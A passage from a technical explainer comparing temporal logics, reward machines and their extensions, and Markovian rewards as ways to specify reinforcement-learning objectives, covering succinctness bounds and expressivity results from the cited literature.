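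The exponential growth occurs only when the length of the history isn't known in advance. If every history has exactly 100 steps and only the final check counts, a machine with at most 100 states can count to the right step and give the point there.

### The general worst case

Converting a formula about the past into a machine produces at most a single exponential increase in size. Whether such a formula is true now depends only on current events and on which of its parts were true one step ago. A machine can therefore evaluate the formula by recording the truth value of each part, which takes at most 2^L states for a formula of length L.

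Formulas about the future can require a doubly exponential number of states, about 2^(2^L). *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) describes the translation, which has two exponential steps. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may guess how the history will continue. The second makes it deterministic by tracking all the guesses that are still possible. The paper adds that the result is usually of manageable size. On infinite histories the worst case is also doubly exponential, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) notes that this bound is tight.

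An example shows where the second exponential comes from. A screen displays binary codes of k digits, one digit per step, with a pause before each code. After a signal, the agent types k digits. It succeeds if the code it typed appeared on the screen at any time. The future formula is "at some pause, for each i from 1 to k, the i-th digit after the pause equals the i-th digit after the signal". Its length grows like k², and for k = 5 it contains 31 atoms and 60 "next" operators.

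A machine, however, must record which codes have appeared. Two different sets of codes must leave it in different states, because some code would succeed after one set and fail after the other. There are 2^k codes of k digits and 2^(2^k) sets of such codes, so five-digit codes require about 4.3 billion states.

The example also shows that a past formula can be far longer than a future formula for the same objective. A machine needs at most 2^L states to check a past formula of length L, so a past formula for this objective must have length at least 2^k. For k = 20, that is over a million, while the future formula has 121 atoms and 840 "next" operators. If the history runs backwards, so that the agent first sees one code and must later find it in a list, the past formula is short and the future formula is long. Artale and colleagues prove that each logic can be exponentially more succinct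 than the other.

The two logics still differ in how much computation they require. A common problem is deciding whether an agent has a strategy that makes a formula true whatever the environment does. Artale and colleagues report that this problem is complete for exponential time with past formulas and for doubly exponential time with future ones. Neither logic always gives shorter formulas, but solving the problem takes much less time in the worst case with past formulas.

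### A small machine that no formula can replace

Now suppose the agent earns a point whenever a has happened an even number of times. The machine needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", but no LTLf formula can express this objective. To see why, take histories in which a happens at every step, so that they differ only in length:

- A formula without temporal operators depends only on the first step, so it has the same truth value for every length.
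- "Next A" at length n depends on A at length n − 1. If the truth value of A stops changing beyond length m, that of "next A" stops changing beyond m + 1.
- "A until B" is true at length n if B is true there, or if A is true there and "A until B" is true at length n − 1. Once A and B have stopped changing, this rule gives the same answer for every greater length.

"Eventually" and "always" can be written with "until", so every formula's truth value stops changing once the string of a's is long enough. But the number of a's keeps alternating between even and odd as the string grows, so no formula can be true exactly when that number is even.

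LTLf can't express this objective when histories can be any length. It can if histories have at most 100 steps, but the objective then takes longer to write in LTLf than as a machine. We can take the earlier parity formula and write "a happens at step i" with i − 1 "next" operators, which gives a formula with at most 11,250 atoms. By the argument above, any formula must nest at least 99 "next" operators, and this number grows with the time limit, while the machine still has two states.

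Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi avoid the problem by using LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf. If b stands for a step without a, and the star means "any number of times, including zero", the expression "(b\* a b\* a)\* b\*" describes an even number of a's. LDLf can express everything a finite automaton can, and its worst-case translation into automata is no larger than LTLf's.

Much less is known about the other direction, from automata to formulas. For automata on infinite histories that have an equivalent formula, *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) proves a triply exponential upper bound on the formula's length. It also reports that nobody had proved the growth must ever be more than linear.

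| Objective | LTLf or past formula | Reward machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a happened exactly k steps ago | length about k | 2^k states |
| the typed code was on the screen | about k² (future), at least 2^k (past) | at least 2^(2^k) states |
| a happened an even number of times | impossible | 2 states |
| a and b happened equally often | impossible | impossible |

### Subroutines, counters and stacks

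No finite automaton can express the last objective in the table, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Several extensions of reward machines can either express more objectives or express the same ones more compactly.

**Subroutines** make reward machines more compact but don't let them express anything new. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let machines call other machines, as long as no machine calls itself, directly or indirectly. They prove that every such hierarchy has an equivalent single machine, which can have exponentially more states and transitions. For example, suppose the first machine waits for a and then b, and each later machine calls the one before it twice. Twenty machines with two transitions each then describe a sequence of 1,048,576 events, while a single machine needs a separate state for each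 of those events.

Counters let a machine compare how often a and b happened. Machines with two or more counters are as powerful as arbitrary programs, so they can express far more than finite reward machines.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward machines with a stack, a pile of symbols from which the machine can read and remove only the top one. In one task, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return by retracing its path. The machine puts each move on the stack and, on the way back, checks each move against the top symbol. It needs only four states. An ordinary reward machine can't do this for paths of arbitrary length, and for paths of ten moves, each in any of four directions, it has to distinguish 4^10 = 1,048,576 paths.

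Varricchione and colleagues prove a different gap, in the size of the agent's policy rather than the length of the objective. The policy is a table with an entry for every combination of environment state and memory. They show that when the agent must repeat a sequence backwards, a machine with counters makes this table at least exponentially larger in the number of steps, because the counters must encode the whole sequence. A policy that sees the whole stack can be just as large. But in the maze, the top symbol is enough to choose the next move, so the policy can ignore the rest.

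The experiments used mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The agent that saw only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in all three. The agent that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did one of the two agents with counters. The other agent with counters never succeeded. The agents with counters struggled partly because each transition could add only a fixed amount, so encoding a long path took exponentially many operations, and episodes probably ran out of time.

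**First-order formulas** can refer to objects in general, as in "every red box is open". *FORM* (2025) uses them in reward machines. With 20 red boxes, writing this formula without quantifiers takes 20 atoms, so the saving is modest. Writing out q nested quantifiers over n objects takes about n^q atoms, which is polynomial in n for fixed q.

Reward machines can also be extended to handle random rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, because they assign one fixed number to each transition. If only the expected total matters and the noise is independent of everything else, we can use the average reward instead. The noise is mainly a problem for a program that tries to learn the machine from observed rewards.

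### What a reward per state cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask whether a Markovian reward can make exactly the acceptable policies the best ones. They also consider rankings of policies and rankings of histories. For each of these three kinds of task, they find cases where no Markovian reward works.

One of their examples has the structure of an exclusive "or". An agent walks back and forth between two rooms and, on each visit, sets the lamp there to red or blue. A policy is acceptable if it uses different colours in the two rooms. With a reward per step, a policy's value is the value of its colour in the first room plus that of its colour in the second. The two acceptable policies together use each colour once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both pairs therefore have the same total value, so no such reward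 can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. For a similar reason, a list of item values can't express the wish for lime and mango together.

The same difficulty arises if a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever one it chooses. A reward machine with five states is enough to reward this behaviour. It has a start state and one state for each possible first direction, and it gives a point for every later move that matches the first.

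Whether a Markovian reward can express these tasks depends on what the state includes. If the state in the lamp example included the colour of the other lamp, a Markovian reward could express the task. If the state included the whole history, a reward for each state could express any utility function over histories with a fixed number of steps. But with 100 steps and two possible events at each step, the reward table would again have 2^100 entries.

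Abel and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that, for a given environment and task, finds a suitable Markovian reward or shows that none exists. They also tested random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less similar.

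Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 languages in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Temporal logic and reward machines turn out to be incomparable:

- Suppose an agent should never break a vase, and each policy has some fixed chance of breaking one at every step. Over an infinite history, every policy with a positive chance eventually breaks a vase. The formula "always, no vase breaks" therefore ranks all of these policies equally and puts the perfectly careful one above them. Discounted rewards from a reward machine can't do this, because a tiny change in the policy changes their expected total only slightly.
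- A single temporal formula is either true or false of a history. If neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, it can't rank three policies as best, middle and worst, but rewards can. Several weighted formulas would also get around this particular limit.

Their results cover only expressivity, and two equally expressive ways of writing objectives can differ enormously in the length they need. For example, they prove that applying an arbitrary function f to the total Markovian reward is as expressive as assigning utilities to histories directly. They choose the rewards so that every history has a different total, and f then maps each total to the desired utility. With 100 steps and two possible events at each step, f may be a table with 2^100 entries.

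Subramani and colleagues also point out that learned reward models usually take a single step as input and return a number. Such a model is still a Markovian reward, so more training data can't enable it to express an objective that no Markovian reward can express.

Some objectives can't be expressed by any utility function over histories, however long. Suppose a policy should reach a goal with a probability of at least one half, and any higher probability is no better. If reaching the goal has utility x and missing it has utility y, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of p · x + (1 − p) · y. This expression is linear in p, so it can't rise at one half and then stay level. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies other tasks that Markovian rewards can't capture, including modal ones, which concern what an agent could do, such as the requirement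 that a robot always be able to return to its starting point. Two robots can have the same history even though only one of them could have turned back, so a utility function over histories can't distinguish them.
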